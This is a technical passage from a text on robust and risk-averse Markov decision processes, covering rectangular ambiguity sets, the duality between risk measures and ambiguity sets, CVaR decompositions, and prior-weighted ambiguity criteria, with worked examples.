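The maximum is nature's one-step problem from the previous section, which a sort or a one-variable search can solve. Convexity is unnecessary here because nature can choose its response to every action in advance.

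| Closed ambiguity set | Policy that is sure to suffice | What the robust Bellman equation gives |
|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | stationary and deterministic | the optimal worst-case cost |
| s-rectangular and convex | stationary, perhaps randomised | the optimal worst-case cost |
| s-rectangular, not convex | history-dependent | the best cost of a stationary policy |
| Not rectangular | history-dependent | an upper bound |

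When an s-rectangular problem calls for randomisation, the planner needs to mix at most k + 1 actions in a state with k free parameters, so one unknown p requires at most two. The probabilities in the mixture can be irrational even when the problem's data are whole numbers. Grand-Clément constructs such a problem with two states and two actions, in which the only optimal stationary policy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

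### Where the condition came from

In 1973, Satia and Lave studied decision processes in which nature picks the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. They noticed that these processes resemble stochastic games, the two-player decision processes Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Their sets of possible probabilities were (s,a)-rectangular, but the general rectangularity condition and its name came from economics.

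Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory of worst-case utility concerned a single choice. Epstein and Schneider later asked whether the same attitude to ambiguity could guide a sequence of choices. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) summarises the answer, which is that worst-case utility has a recursive form and is consistent over time when the set of distributions is rectangular. Without this consistency, a plan that is best today can look wrong tomorrow even if nothing unexpected happens.

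Iyengar derived a Bellman equation for countably many states and actions, with rectangularity as the central assumption. Nilim and El Ghaoui reached similar results for finite problems at about the same time. Both used sets that are rectangular in states and actions. Le Tallec's 2007 thesis and a 2013 paper by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the theory to sets that are rectangular only in states, and the 2013 paper introduced the term "s-rectangular". Shapiro (2014), in *Rectangular sets of probability measures*, instead defined rectangularity by whether a multistage problem decomposes into steps.

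### One unknown number, three worst cases

In the three-state process, the shape of the set of models matters a great deal. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p, and each visit to the bad state costs 1. With γ = 0.9, if a policy leads to the bad state with probability q at every visit to the start, its expected cost is about 4.74q.

Suppose that p is fixed and is either 0 or 1. One action is then always right, and a single trial shows which. The planner chooses the first action by tossing a fair coin, keeps to that action if it leads to the good state, and otherwise switches permanently. The only possible cost comes one period after the start and has probability one half, so the expected cost is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 under either value of p. No policy can guarantee a lower expected cost, because making the first action more likely to be right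 under one value of p makes it more likely to be wrong under the other.

Grand-Clément adapts this example from *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023). The set is s-rectangular but not convex. The robust Bellman equation gives 2.37, the cost of tossing a coin at every visit and never learning anything.

Now let p be any fixed number between 0 and 1. This set is convex, and tossing a coin to choose the action at every visit achieves the optimal worst-case cost, 4.74 × 0.5 ≈ 2.37. Memory cannot lower the worst-case cost, because when p is one half, both actions lead to the bad state half of the time and past outcomes don't help choose between them.

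Finally, if nature sets the two actions' probabilities separately, it can make both actions lead to the bad state with certainty. Every policy then has q = 1 and costs 4.74, the most that the process can cost from the start. The criterion therefore ranks all policies equally.

Adding the values between 0 and 1 to the first set raises the optimal cost fivefold, even though each is less extreme than the two values already there, because one trial no longer reveals p. The figure of 0.45 also depends on p staying fixed. If nature could choose between p = 0 and p = 1 afresh at each visit, for instance by tossing a coin, past outcomes would be useless and the optimal cost would again be 2.37.

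A planner who faces an unknown p between 0 and 1 should still use experience. One policy that does so tosses a coin at the first visit, then repeats the last action if it led to the good state and switches if it led to the bad one. From the second visit onwards, this policy takes action 1 with probability p, so it reaches the bad state with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Its cost is about 0.45 + 7.67p(1 − p), which gives 2.37 when p is one half, 1.68 when p is 0.8, and 0.45 when p is 0 or 1. It matches permanent coin tossing in the worst case and has a lower cost for every other p. The robust criterion ranks the two policies equally because it depends only on the worst law, and robust value iteration returns the inferior one.

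The jump from 2.37 to 4.74 has a different cause, which is that the two actions are no longer linked. The size of the jump depends on the size of the set. With p between 0.4 and 0.8, removing the link raised the worst cost only to 2.84.

### Sets that link different states

Links between states cause trouble even in a one-period problem, such as this simplified version of another of Grand-Clément's examples. The parameter p can be anywhere between 0 and 1 but is the same in states A and B. In state A the planner has no choice and incurs a cost of p. In state B a safe action has zero cost, and a risky action has an expected cost of 1 − 2p.

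A planner who is sure to start in B should take the safe action, because the risky one costs 1 when p = 0. If A and B are equally likely starting states, always taking the safe action in B has a worst-case expected cost of 1/2, at p = 1. Choosing between the two actions in B by a coin toss has an expected cost of 1/4 for every p, because a higher p raises the cost in A but lowers it in B. The right decision in B thus depends on the chance of having started in A, and no policy is best for all starting distributions. A Bellman equation cannot capture this because it determines the action in B using only what can happen from B onwards.

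For general sets the computation is intractable too, even when the policy is fixed and the planner only wants to know its worst-case cost. Grand-Clément presents a proof due to Joel Goh and coauthors, which uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem. This problem asks whether a directed graph has a closed tour that visits each of its n vertices exactly once, and it is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all cases in polynomial time. In terms of costs, the construction works like this:

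1. The vertices are the states, and there is only one action. One vertex is home, and every period spent away from home costs 1.
2. The ambiguity set contains the laws that move only along edges of the graph and whose arrival probabilities at each vertex, summed over all departure vertices, equal one. These are simple linear constraints, and the set is convex.
3. Under any such law the mean time to return home is at most n. For a given mean return time, the discounted number of visits home is smallest when the return time is constant. The worst-case cost is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γⁿ), and nature attains this value only if the system returns home after exactly n steps with certainty.
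4. A theorem of Birkhoff states that every law in the set is an average of deterministic ones in which each vertex has one successor and one predecessor. If the return always takes n steps, each of these deterministic laws must trace a tour of the whole graph.

Deciding whether the worst-case cost reaches the bound therefore also decides whether a tour exists. The constraint on arrivals makes the problem hard. Without it, nature could pick an edge at each vertex independently, so the ambiguity set would be rectangular and value iteration would find the worst case quickly.

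Grand-Clément proves that rectangularity can hardly be relaxed if the method has to work for every cost function. For a closed convex set, the robust Bellman equation gives the optimal worst-case cost for all cost functions, discount factors and starting distributions exactly when the set is s-rectangular. The simpler equation, with one action per state, does so exactly when the set is (s,a)-rectangular. The robust Bellman equation takes the worst P_s in each state separately. If the set is not rectangular, there are cost functions for which no single law in the set is worst in every state. The equation then returns the worst case over the smallest s-rectangular set that contains 𝒫. This is still an upper bound, but it may be much too high.

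A similar theorem shows that, with at least two states and two actions, a closed convex ambiguity set must be s-rectangular to guarantee, for all costs and discount factors, a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution.

These theorems cover all possible costs, so other sets may still work for particular kinds of cost. The main example is factor models, which Goyal and Grand-Clément analyse in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018). Every distribution P(· | s, a) is a mixture of the same r distributions w₁, …, w_r, with known weights that depend on s and a. Nature chooses each w_j from its own set, and each choice affects many states. If costs depend only on the current state and action, the w_j with the highest average of V is the worst choice for every state and action at once, so nature never has to trade off one state against another. A Bellman equation then holds, and some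 deterministic policy is optimal. In a medical model, the factors might be a few underlying courses of a disease, which all patients share but whose details are uncertain. Mannor and coauthors describe another exception, k-rectangular sets, which allow limited coupling between states.

A more tentative case is a ball around the whole nominal law with one joint budget. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that we can infer little about such balls from the standard hardness proofs when the radius is small, because the hard instances need a set whose L1 diameter is twice the number of states. A ball with one small budget is more like a knapsack problem with little capacity, which is much easier. This analogy is not a guarantee, but such sets deserve attention because they avoid the excess caution of assuming that every estimation error takes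 its worst value at once.

### Solving large s-rectangular problems

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem solved the min-max problem in each state as a linear or conic program with commercial software, which is practical mainly for small instances. For ambiguity sets that limit the actions' total deviation to a budget κ, Ho and colleagues reduced the min-max problem to much simpler problems, one for each action.

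By the minimax theorem, the value is the same if nature moves first. Nature then maximizes the lowest expected cost-to-go among the actions, which means finding the highest level θ to which it can raise the expected cost-to-go of every action at once. Given θ, one computes the smallest deviation for each action that raises its expected cost-to-go to that level. Nature can reach θ if these deviations add up to no more than κ, so a search over θ finds the highest reachable level.

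For example, suppose that action 1 leads to a cost-to-go of 10 with nominal probability 0.2, action 2 does so with nominal probability 0.3, and both otherwise cost nothing. Nature can move a total of 0.2 of probability mass, split between the actions in any way. To raise the expected cost of both actions to θ, nature must move θ/10 − 0.2 for action 1 and θ/10 − 0.3 for action 2, and these add up to 0.2 when θ = 3.5. The planner can keep the expected cost at 3.5 by choosing between the actions with a fair coin toss. The toss has a nominal expected cost of 2.5, and nature can add at most 0.5 × 10 × 0.2 = 1 because each action is taken only half of the time. If nature had a separate budget of 0.2 for each action, the planner's best choice would be action 1, at an expected cost of 4.

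The 2026 version of this work covers weighted L1 and L2 distances as well as divergences such as KL. Its algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than a leading commercial solver. For weighted L1 distances, their time complexity is an order of magnitude better than that of a specialised method from 2018. The algorithms do not handle ambiguity sets that cannot be expressed through a sum of the different actions' deviations, such as ellipsoids that link the actions' errors.

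Some alternative methods have larger drawbacks. Derman and coauthors showed in 2021 that certain s-rectangular problems are equivalent to ordinary ones with a penalty term, so they can be solved almost as fast as a problem with a known law. However, their model may let nature choose negative probabilities, or probabilities that don't add up to one, so the policies can be overcautious. Policy iteration also works for robust problems, but evaluating each policy requires solving nature's whole decision process. Linear programming, a standard method when the law is known, is hard to extend to robust problems because the min-max in the robust Bellman equation is in general neither convex nor concave in V. Grand-Clément and Petrik found a convex formulation in 2024, but it needs exponentially large coefficients and is not yet practical.

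### Who moves first

The value of the game between planner and nature depends on what each knows when choosing. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) models the s-rectangular problem as a stochastic game in which planner and nature choose simultaneously, and nature's moves in state s are the corner points of 𝒫_s. An (s,a)-rectangular problem is closer to a game of perfect information, where nature sees the planner's action before choosing its own.

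This explains the gap between 2.37 and 4.74 in the three-state process. If nature must choose p before the planner tosses the coin, every p does equal damage. If it can choose after the toss, it picks p = 0 against action 1 and p = 1 against action 2. An (s,a)-rectangular model therefore makes sense when nature's choices can plausibly differ between actions, as with estimation errors from separate samples. It is too pessimistic when one physical quantity drives the outcomes of all actions.

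Bäuerle and Glauner study the version in which, in each period, nature sees the controller's action and then chooses a distribution from the ambiguity set. They allow general state and action spaces and unbounded costs, over a finite horizon. Under their continuity and compactness assumptions, both sides have optimal deterministic policies, and the controller gains nothing by randomising because nature sees the realised action before choosing.

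They also give a one-period example in which the order of moves matters. The controller picks a number a between 0 and 1, and nature picks the probability p that a random variable Z equals 1 instead of 0. The cost is −(a − Z)², so the controller wants a to be far from Z.

- If nature sees a, it puts Z at the nearer end. The controller's best choice is the middle, a = 1/2, and the cost is −1/4.
- If the controller draws a uniformly and nature has to choose p without seeing the draw, the average squared distance from either end is 1/3. The cost is −1/3 for every p, so the optimal cost with hidden randomisation is at most −1/3.
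- If nature has to announce p first, the controller goes to the end that Z is less likely to take, at a cost of −max(p, 1 − p). Nature's best choice is p = 1/2, and the cost is −1/2.

The controller can do better than a uniform draw by tossing a coin between a = 0 and a = 1 and hiding the result from nature. The cost is then −1/2 for every p, the same as if nature had moved first. So the whole difference between −1/4 and −1/2 comes from nature seeing the action before it chooses p.

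The order doesn't matter when the expected cost is convex in the controller's choice and concave in nature's, and both choose from convex sets, at least one of them compact. It matters in the example because −(a − Z)² is concave in a. If the cost were (a − Z)², the controller would choose a = 1/2, nature would choose p = 1/2, and the expected cost would be 1/4 in either order. Bäuerle and Glauner prove a similar result for problems whose state is a real number. Hidden randomisation creates the missing convexity, because the expected cost is linear in the probabilities of a random draw. For the same reason, there is no gap between the two orders for convex s-rectangular sets.

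The gap also disappears if nature moves first but chooses a separate p for each possible action. Nature then has a reply to anything the controller does, so the cost in the example stays at −1/4 in both orders. This is what moving first means for an (s,a)-rectangular set, which is why the order does not matter there even without convexity.

Nature may choose its laws during the process or before it begins. Li and Shapiro (2023), in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*, compare the two cases for finite horizons. In the game formulation, nature sees the current state at each stage and then picks a law. In the static formulation, which most papers on robust decision processes use, nature fixes the laws for all stages in advance. Seeing the state can only help nature, so the optimal cost in the game is at least as high as in the static problem. The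 two costs are equal if, for every policy, each stage has one law that is worst in every state, because seeing the state then gives nature no advantage. Li and Shapiro show that s-rectangular sets, (s,a)-rectangular sets and factor models meet this condition.

Even when the two formulations agree, the optimal cost can depend on whether the planner or nature moves first. Li and Shapiro give an example with two actions that lead to the costlier of two states with probabilities p and 1 − p, where p lies either between 0 and 1/4 or between 3/4 and 1. If the two states cost 1 and 0, a planner who moves first can guarantee an expected cost of 1/2, but no lower, by tossing a coin to choose the action. If nature has to fix p first, the planner takes the better action and the expected cost is at most 1/4. This gap disappears if p can also take the values in between, since nature can then choose p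 = 1/2.

Such gaps affect whether a planner benefits from remembering the past. Li and Shapiro prove that memory doesn't help if nature's choice depends only on the stage and the current state, and the order of moves makes no difference. If nature's choice can also depend on the past, memory doesn't help whether or not there is a gap. Neither result covers the three-state process with p fixed at 0 or 1, because nature would do far worse by moving first and must repeat the same choice at every visit. That repetition lets a planner who remembers one outcome avoid all later costs.

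## Why aversion to risk amounts to fear of a wrong model

A robust planner distrusts the transition law and minimises the worst expected cost, while a risk-averse planner may know the law exactly and still accept a higher expected cost to guard against bad outcomes. The two often end up doing the same calculation because many of the usual risk measures are themselves worst-case expectations.

### The dual representation

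Let X be a random cost with finitely many outcomes and a known probability law P. Grand-Clément gives the link as a theorem in two parts. If a risk measure ρ is coherent, there is a closed, convex set 𝒬 of probability laws, the risk envelope, such that

ρ(X) = max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[X],

where E_Q is the expected cost when the outcomes have probabilities Q instead of P. A convex risk measure is monotone, translation-invariant and convex, but it need not be positively homogeneous. In that case nature can pick any Q, but a penalty h(Q) reduces what it gains:

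ρ(X) = max over Q of { E_Q[X] − h(Q) }.

The penalty can be infinite, which rules Q out altogether.

This holds because a convex function is the maximum of all the linear functions, each shifted by a constant, that never exceed it. A linear function of X multiplies each outcome's cost by a weight and adds up the results. No weight can be negative, because lowering the cost of that outcome far enough would then push the linear function above ρ, which cannot rise when a cost falls. The weights must also add up to one, because adding k to every cost changes ρ by k, whether k is positive or negative. The weights are therefore a probability law, and the constant is its penalty. If ρ is also positively homogeneous, scaling up the costs makes any finite constant negligible, so only the expectations remain. Value at risk is not convex and has no such representation.

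For CVaR, the envelope contains every law under which no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/τ. The law with the highest expected cost multiplies the probability of the costliest outcome by 1/τ, then that of the next costliest, and so on until the new probabilities add up to one. These outcomes had a total original probability of τ, so the expected cost is the average over the worst fraction τ, which is the CVaR. Take the gamble from the first section, which costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. With τ = 0.2, the probability of the loss can rise fivefold to 0.5, which gives an expected cost of 5. With τ = 0.1, the loss can become certain, and the expected cost is 10.

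For the entropic measure, the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence divided by λ:

(1/λ) log E_P[exp(λX)] = max over Q of { E_Q[X] − D(Q‖P)/λ }.

This follows from the inequality used to solve nature's one-step problem for a KL ball. Nature's best choice is again the law Q* proportional to P exp(λX). In the gamble with λ = 0.1, Q* raises the chance of the loss from 0.1 to 0.232. The expected cost becomes 2.32, and subtracting the penalty of 0.73 gives the entropic risk of 1.59 from the first section. With λ = 1, Q* makes the loss almost certain, the penalty is 2.30, and the entropic risk is 7.70.

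A hard limit on the divergence gives another coherent measure, the entropic value at risk (EVaR). With tail share τ, EVaR is the worst expected cost over all laws Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ log(1/τ), which form a KL ball of radius log(1/τ) around P. In the machine example, a ball of radius 0.05 gave a worst expected cost of 3.26, so 3.26 is also the EVaR of the nominal cost-to-go for τ ≈ 0.95.

| Risk measure | What nature may do | Chance of the loss afterwards | Value for the gamble |
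|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | nothing | 0.1 | 1 |
| Entropic, λ = 0.1 | change anything, at a price of 10 per unit of divergence | 0.232 | 1.59 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.2 | multiply each probability by at most 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| EVaR, τ = 0.2 | change the law up to a divergence of log 5 | 0.865 | 8.65 |
| Worst case | change anything, but keep impossible outcomes impossible | 1 | 10 |

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent reached the entropic formula by starting from fear of a wrong model. In their version of robust control, a policymaker has a baseline model of the economy but suspects that it is wrong. The policymaker prepares for the alternative model with the largest value of harm minus θ times its divergence from the baseline. The more the policymaker trusts the baseline, the higher θ is. In a one-off decision, a policymaker with θ = 1/λ makes the same choice as someone who trusts the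 baseline completely and has entropic risk aversion λ.

### Two rounds of the gamble

Over several periods, it matters whether the limit on nature applies to each step or to the whole path. Suppose the planner faces the gamble twice, with independent outcomes, no discounting and τ = 0.1. The total cost is 20 with probability 0.01, 10 with probability 0.18 and 0 with probability 0.81.

Static CVaR applies the risk measure once, to the total cost. The worst tenth of outcomes consists of a cost of 20 with probability 0.01 and a cost of 10 with probability 0.09, so the static CVaR is (0.2 + 0.9)/0.1 = 11. Nested CVaR applies the measure to each round in turn, starting with the last. Just before the second round, the CVaR of that round is 10, whatever happened in the first. At the start, the planner therefore faces either 10 or 20, and the CVaR of that is 20.

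In the nested case, nature may multiply the chance of a loss by ten in each round. It can therefore make both losses certain, which raises the probability of losing twice a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1. In the static case, the tenfold limit applies to the probability of the whole path. If nature uses all of it to make the first loss certain, the second loss keeps its original probability of 0.1, and the expected total loss is 10 + 1 = 11. Using it all on the second round gives the same total.

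The gap widens with the horizon. Over ten rounds, the mean is 10, the static CVaR is about 28.5, and the nested CVaR is 100, which is the cost of losing every round. The probability of losing every round is one in ten billion.

The entropic measure has no such gap. With λ = 0.1, the two rounds have a risk of 3.17, twice that of a single round, whether we evaluate them together or round by round. The divergence between two laws for a whole path equals the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so the total penalty on nature is the same whether we apply it once to the whole path or at every step.

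### Time consistency

Static CVaR can make planners disagree with their own future decisions, although it looks more reasonable here. Suppose that before the second round the planner can pay 5 to skip it. After the first round, the second has a CVaR of 10, so the planner will want to pay whether or not the first round brought a loss. Before the first round, however, a plan to pay has a static CVaR of 15, and a plan to refuse has one of 11. The planner therefore plans to refuse, despite knowing that they will later want to pay.

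Time consistency rules this out. Suppose two plans have the same costs until tomorrow, and the first will look at least as good as the second in every possible state tomorrow. A time-consistent planner must then find the first at least as good today. Nested CVaR satisfies this in the example, because it assigns 15 to paying and 20 to refusing.

The formal theory uses one risk measure per period. In *Risk-Averse Optimal Path Problems for Markov Models*, Ruszczyński and Çavuş (2011) define a dynamic risk measure as a sequence of monotone conditional risk measures. Each assigns the remaining costs a value that may depend on what the planner has observed so far. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) reports an earlier result that the only time-consistent measures are those that iterate static risk measures.

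Applying CVaR at each step makes the result depend on when information arrives. If the planner learned the total of both rounds in a single step, the nested CVaR would be 11. When the same total emerges in two stages, it is 20. Nested CVaR is therefore not a law-invariant measure of total cost. According to Grand-Clément, under fairly general assumptions, only the entropic family, including its two limits, the mean and the worst case, is both law-invariant and time-consistent. Within that family, only the limits are coherent. A planner who wants CVaR therefore has to give up either law invariance or time consistency.

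### Markov risk measures

A nested measure could still treat the same state differently depending on how the system got there. Andrzej Ruszczyński's Markov risk measures exclude this by letting the risk of the next step depend on the past only through the current state and action. They lead to the Bellman equation

V(s) = minₐ ρ_sa( c(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ),

where s′ follows the known law P(· | s, a) and ρ_sa is the risk measure for that step. If ρ_sa is coherent, it equals the worst expected cost over its risk envelope 𝒫_sa, so this is the robust Bellman equation for an (s,a)-rectangular set. For CVaR, 𝒫_sa contains the laws with p(s′) ≤ P(s′ | s, a)/τ for every next state. For EVaR, it is a KL ball of radius log(1/τ) around P(· | s, a). The earlier results on value iteration and deterministic policies therefore apply.

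In the three-state process, the two problems give the same value for action 1 but different values for action 2. Suppose a planner knows that p = 0.7 and uses nested CVaR with τ = 0.5. Action 1 leads to the bad state with probability 0.3, which nature may double to 0.6, so always taking action 1 has a value of 2.84. A risk-neutral planner who thought p lay between 0.4 and 0.8 assigned the same value to this policy. For action 2, the nested CVaR is 4.74, while the worst expected cost over that interval is 3.79. The CVaR set is wider here because nature may scale the larger probability of 0.7 by up to a factor of two, which is enough to make the bad state certain.

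Osogami's *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* proves the equivalence for finite horizons. It calls a risk-sensitive and a robust problem equivalent if they have the same states and the same optimal action in every state, for any values of the numerical parameters. Iterated CVaR is equivalent to a robust problem with the limit of 1/τ on each transition probability. The result also holds when immediate costs are random and their distribution is also uncertain, with the same limit on their probabilities. The planner then replaces each immediate cost with its CVaR.

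Osogami also addresses a weakness of the CVaR set. With a small τ, the worst-case model assigns no probability to the best outcomes, and with a large τ, the set may be too small to guard against the worst ones. A weighted average of CVaRs with different values of τ avoids both problems. In the machine example, the costs-to-go of 0, 4 and 10 have nominal probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. CVaR with τ = 0.2 changes these probabilities to 0, 0.5 and 0.5, for a value of 7. An equally weighted average of this CVaR and the mean, which is CVaR with τ = 1, gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and a value of 4.6. This triples the nominal probability of the worst outcome but still takes the best one into account.

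His other result concerns planners who minimise E[exp(λ × total cost)], a criterion that ranks policies the same way as the entropic measure. In the equivalent robust problem, nature can choose any transition probabilities that keep impossible moves impossible, and the objective subtracts the expected sum of the step-by-step divergences, divided by λ. The paper prints this penalty as λ times the divergence, which conflicts with its definition of the entropic measure. With the printed formula, the gamble at λ = 0.1 would have a risk of 9.77 instead of 1.59.

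### A budget for the whole path

Static CVaR also corresponds to a robust problem, but with a different ambiguity set. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) let nature multiply each transition probability by a factor, provided that the new probabilities sum to one and the product of the factors along any path is at most a budget η. They proved that the highest expected cost nature can reach against a fixed policy is the CVaR of the total cost with τ = 1/η.

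This follows from the dual representation when whole paths serve as outcomes. A path's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so the product of nature's factors along the path is the factor by which its probability changes. Limiting that product to 1/τ gives exactly the CVaR envelope. Chow and colleagues describe the budget as the number of things that can go wrong. Nature can make one step much worse or several steps somewhat worse, but it cannot make every step as bad as possible.

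The theorem is stated for factors that depend on the current and the next state, which is not always enough. Grand-Clément shows that any probability distribution over whole paths can be split into transition probabilities, but that these may depend on the entire history. Even with three rounds of the gamble, nature can reach the static CVaR of 12.9 (at τ = 0.1) only if the altered chance of a loss in the third round depends on the outcomes of both earlier rounds.

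The budget makes the set non-rectangular, because a factor that nature uses in one state reduces what it can do in the next. A Bellman equation over the original states therefore fails. Chow and colleagues add a second state variable y, the tail share that applies to the rest of the path. It starts at τ. If nature multiplies the probability of moving to s′ by ξ(s′), the tail share there becomes yξ(s′). Their equation is

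V(s, y) = minₐ max over ξ of Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) [ c(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, yξ(s′)) ],

where each factor lies between 0 and 1/y and the altered probabilities add up to one. In the two-round gamble, y starts at 0.1. If nature uses a factor of ten on the first loss, y becomes 1, and the CVaR of the second round is simply its mean.

Because y is continuous, the algorithm computes V at selected values and interpolates between them. Chow and colleagues tested it on path planning over a grid with thousands of states. They also gave proofs that it found optimal policies for every tail share in a single run, and other researchers built on these results for years.

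The optimality claim is wrong. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, found a counterexample with a single decision. Here it is restated in costs, with 100 added to each to avoid negative numbers. The system starts in state A or B with equal probability. The cost in B is 90. In A, a safe action costs 100, and a risky one costs 150 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The tail share is 0.5.

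With the safe action, the worst half of outcomes is state A, and the CVaR is 100. With the risky action, the worst half consists of a cost of 150 with probability 0.2 and 90 with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is 114. The planner should choose the safe action, so the best achievable CVaR is 100, but the recursion gives 96.

This happens because the recursion reverses the order of moves. Nature first sets z, the altered probability of starting in A, and the planner then chooses the action for A after seeing z. In this example, the tail share in A also equals z. If nature set z = 1, only the mean would matter in A, and the planner would switch to the risky action, whose mean cost is 60. Nature therefore stops at z = 0.6, where both actions have a CVaR of 100, and the total is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96. A real planner has to commit to an action before nature sets z. If the planner commits to the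 safe action, nature can set z = 1, which gives a cost of 100. The actions also tie at z = 0.6, so the recursion gives no reason to avoid the risky one, even though its true CVaR is 114.

A finer grid for y cannot repair this, and the error makes a policy look safer than it is. The decomposition is correct for a policy fixed in advance, because no later choice can then respond to nature. Hau and colleagues suggest that this is why nobody had noticed the problem. They also show that a published decomposition for EVaR fails even for a fixed policy. The one for value at risk works for optimisation too, because value at risk, in terms of costs, is a minimum over ways to divide the tail share among states, and the order of two minimisations doesn't affect the result.

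Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to policies that choose actions based on y. In the recursion, y changes with the factors nature considers, and so do the policy's actions. During operation, the planner computes y from one choice of factors, so each history leads to one action, and nature may have a more harmful reply to those actions than the recursion allowed. Godbout and Durand also construct a decision process in which no single policy based on s and y is optimal for every initial tail share, and they advise training a separate policy for each level of risk aversion. Adding the cost so far to the state, instead of y, avoids the problem that Hau and colleagues found.

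Static CVaR can still be interpreted as giving nature a limited budget for changing the model. For each fixed policy, the CVaR equals the worst-case expected value within that budget, but finding the best policy is harder than it appeared from the recursion.

### From an ambiguity set to a risk measure

Conversely, the worst expected cost over any set of laws is a coherent function of the costs, though it need not be law-invariant like CVaR. With a Wasserstein ball, for example, the worst case depends on which states have high costs, because the ball allows more probability to move between nearby states than between distant ones.

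Bäuerle and Glauner give conditions under which the worst expected cost is a spectral risk measure. This is a weighted average of the quantiles of the cost, in which higher quantiles never have lower weights. CVaR is the case with weight 1/τ on the worst fraction τ and zero elsewhere. They assume a real-valued state in which higher values are costlier, and describe each law by its density, the factor by which it multiplies the nominal probabilities. Their conditions are:

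- If the set contains a density, it contains every other density with the same distribution. Nature can then always put the largest factors on the highest costs.
- One density in the set is the most variable, in the sense that it has the highest expected value of every convex function.
- No single outcome has positive nominal probability, so nature can rearrange the factors freely.

The quantiles of the most variable density are then the weights of the risk measure. For the CVaR set, this density equals 1/τ with probability τ and zero otherwise. A KL ball satisfies the condition on rearrangements but has no most variable density, because the worst-case density depends on the size of the costs as well as their order. EVaR is therefore coherent and law-invariant but not spectral.

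If, in addition, a single random number drives each transition and higher values always lead to costlier states, the worst-case distribution of that number is the same for every state and action. The robust problem then reduces to an ordinary decision process with a more pessimistic distribution. A similar simplification occurs in Bäuerle and Glauner's example of a wind turbine with a battery, whose owner has to announce in advance how much energy to deliver. Since less wind is never better for the owner, the owner can plan for a single distribution if, for every threshold, it makes wind below that threshold more likely than all the others in the ambiguity set do.

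### Taste and evidence

Li and Shapiro discuss law-invariant coherent risk measures as a natural way to construct ambiguity sets. Such sets are convenient, but they come from the nominal law and an attitude to risk, so they contain no information about which other laws are plausible.

Suppose the gamble's loss probability of 0.1 is an estimate from 100 past rounds. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.16. With 10,000 rounds and the same frequency, it runs from 0.094 to 0.106. CVaR with τ = 0.2 allows the probability to rise to 0.5 in both cases. Even the milder entropic measure with λ = 0.1 uses a probability of 0.232, under which 10 losses in 100 rounds are about 350 times less likely than under 0.1. A risk-averse planner need not find 0.232 believable, because it only reflects how much the planner dislikes the loss.

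The set can also be far too small. Like a KL ball around the observed frequencies, the envelopes of the risk measures in the table above exclude any outcome missing from the record. An action that led to the good state in all three of its trials therefore counts as perfectly safe, although three successes are compatible with a failure probability of up to 63% at the 95% level. CVaR also allows probabilities to be scaled up by the same factor whether an action has three trials or three thousand.

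A planner can instead try to choose the risk parameter τ from data. In the gamble, τ would have to be about 0.63 after 100 rounds and 0.94 after 10,000 to cover the upper end of the interval, and other states and actions would need other values. Hansen and Sargent choose their penalty in a related way, by asking how hard it would be to tell the worst-case model from the baseline with the available data. A parameter chosen this way measures doubt about the model rather than how much the planner minds bad luck, so a planner with both concerns cannot express them with a single τ.

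## Weighing models by a prior instead of taking the worst

A robust planner judges a policy by the worst law in the ambiguity set, even if that law is barely plausible. A planner who can say how probable the different laws are need not be so extreme. Let θ label the candidate models, let P_θ be the transition law of model θ, and let μ₀ be the planner's prior over the models, which may already reflect past data. A two-stage criterion scores a policy π as follows:

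1. For each model θ, compute the policy's expected total cost J(π, θ).
2. Treat J(π, θ) as a random cost, where θ has the distribution μ₀, and apply an outer risk measure to it.

Step 1 averages over operating risk, so this planner is averse only to model ambiguity.

Suppose p in the three-state process with γ = 0.9 is fixed at either 0.8 or 0.4, with prior probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Always taking action 1 has an expected cost of 0.95 under the first model and 2.84 under the second. Choosing the action by a coin toss at every visit has an expected cost of 2.37 under both.

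| Outer risk measure | Always action 1 | Coin toss at every visit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.52 | 2.37 |
| Entropic, λ = 1 | 1.94 | 2.37 |
| Entropic, λ = 3 | 2.44 | 2.37 |
| Worst case | 2.84 | 2.37 |

When the outer measure is the mean, this is the ordinary Bayesian problem. As λ grows, the entropic score approaches the robust criterion over all models with positive prior probability. The planner still prefers action 1 at λ = 1 but switches to the hedge by λ = 3.

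### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Economists know the two-stage criterion as the smooth ambiguity model. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, rank choices by

E_μ[ φ( E_θ[u] ) ],

where E_θ[u] is the expected utility under model θ, μ is the belief about the models, and φ is an increasing function. The shape of u describes the attitude to risk, and the shape of φ describes the attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the person is an ordinary Bayesian. If φ is concave, the person dislikes it when expected utility varies from model to model.

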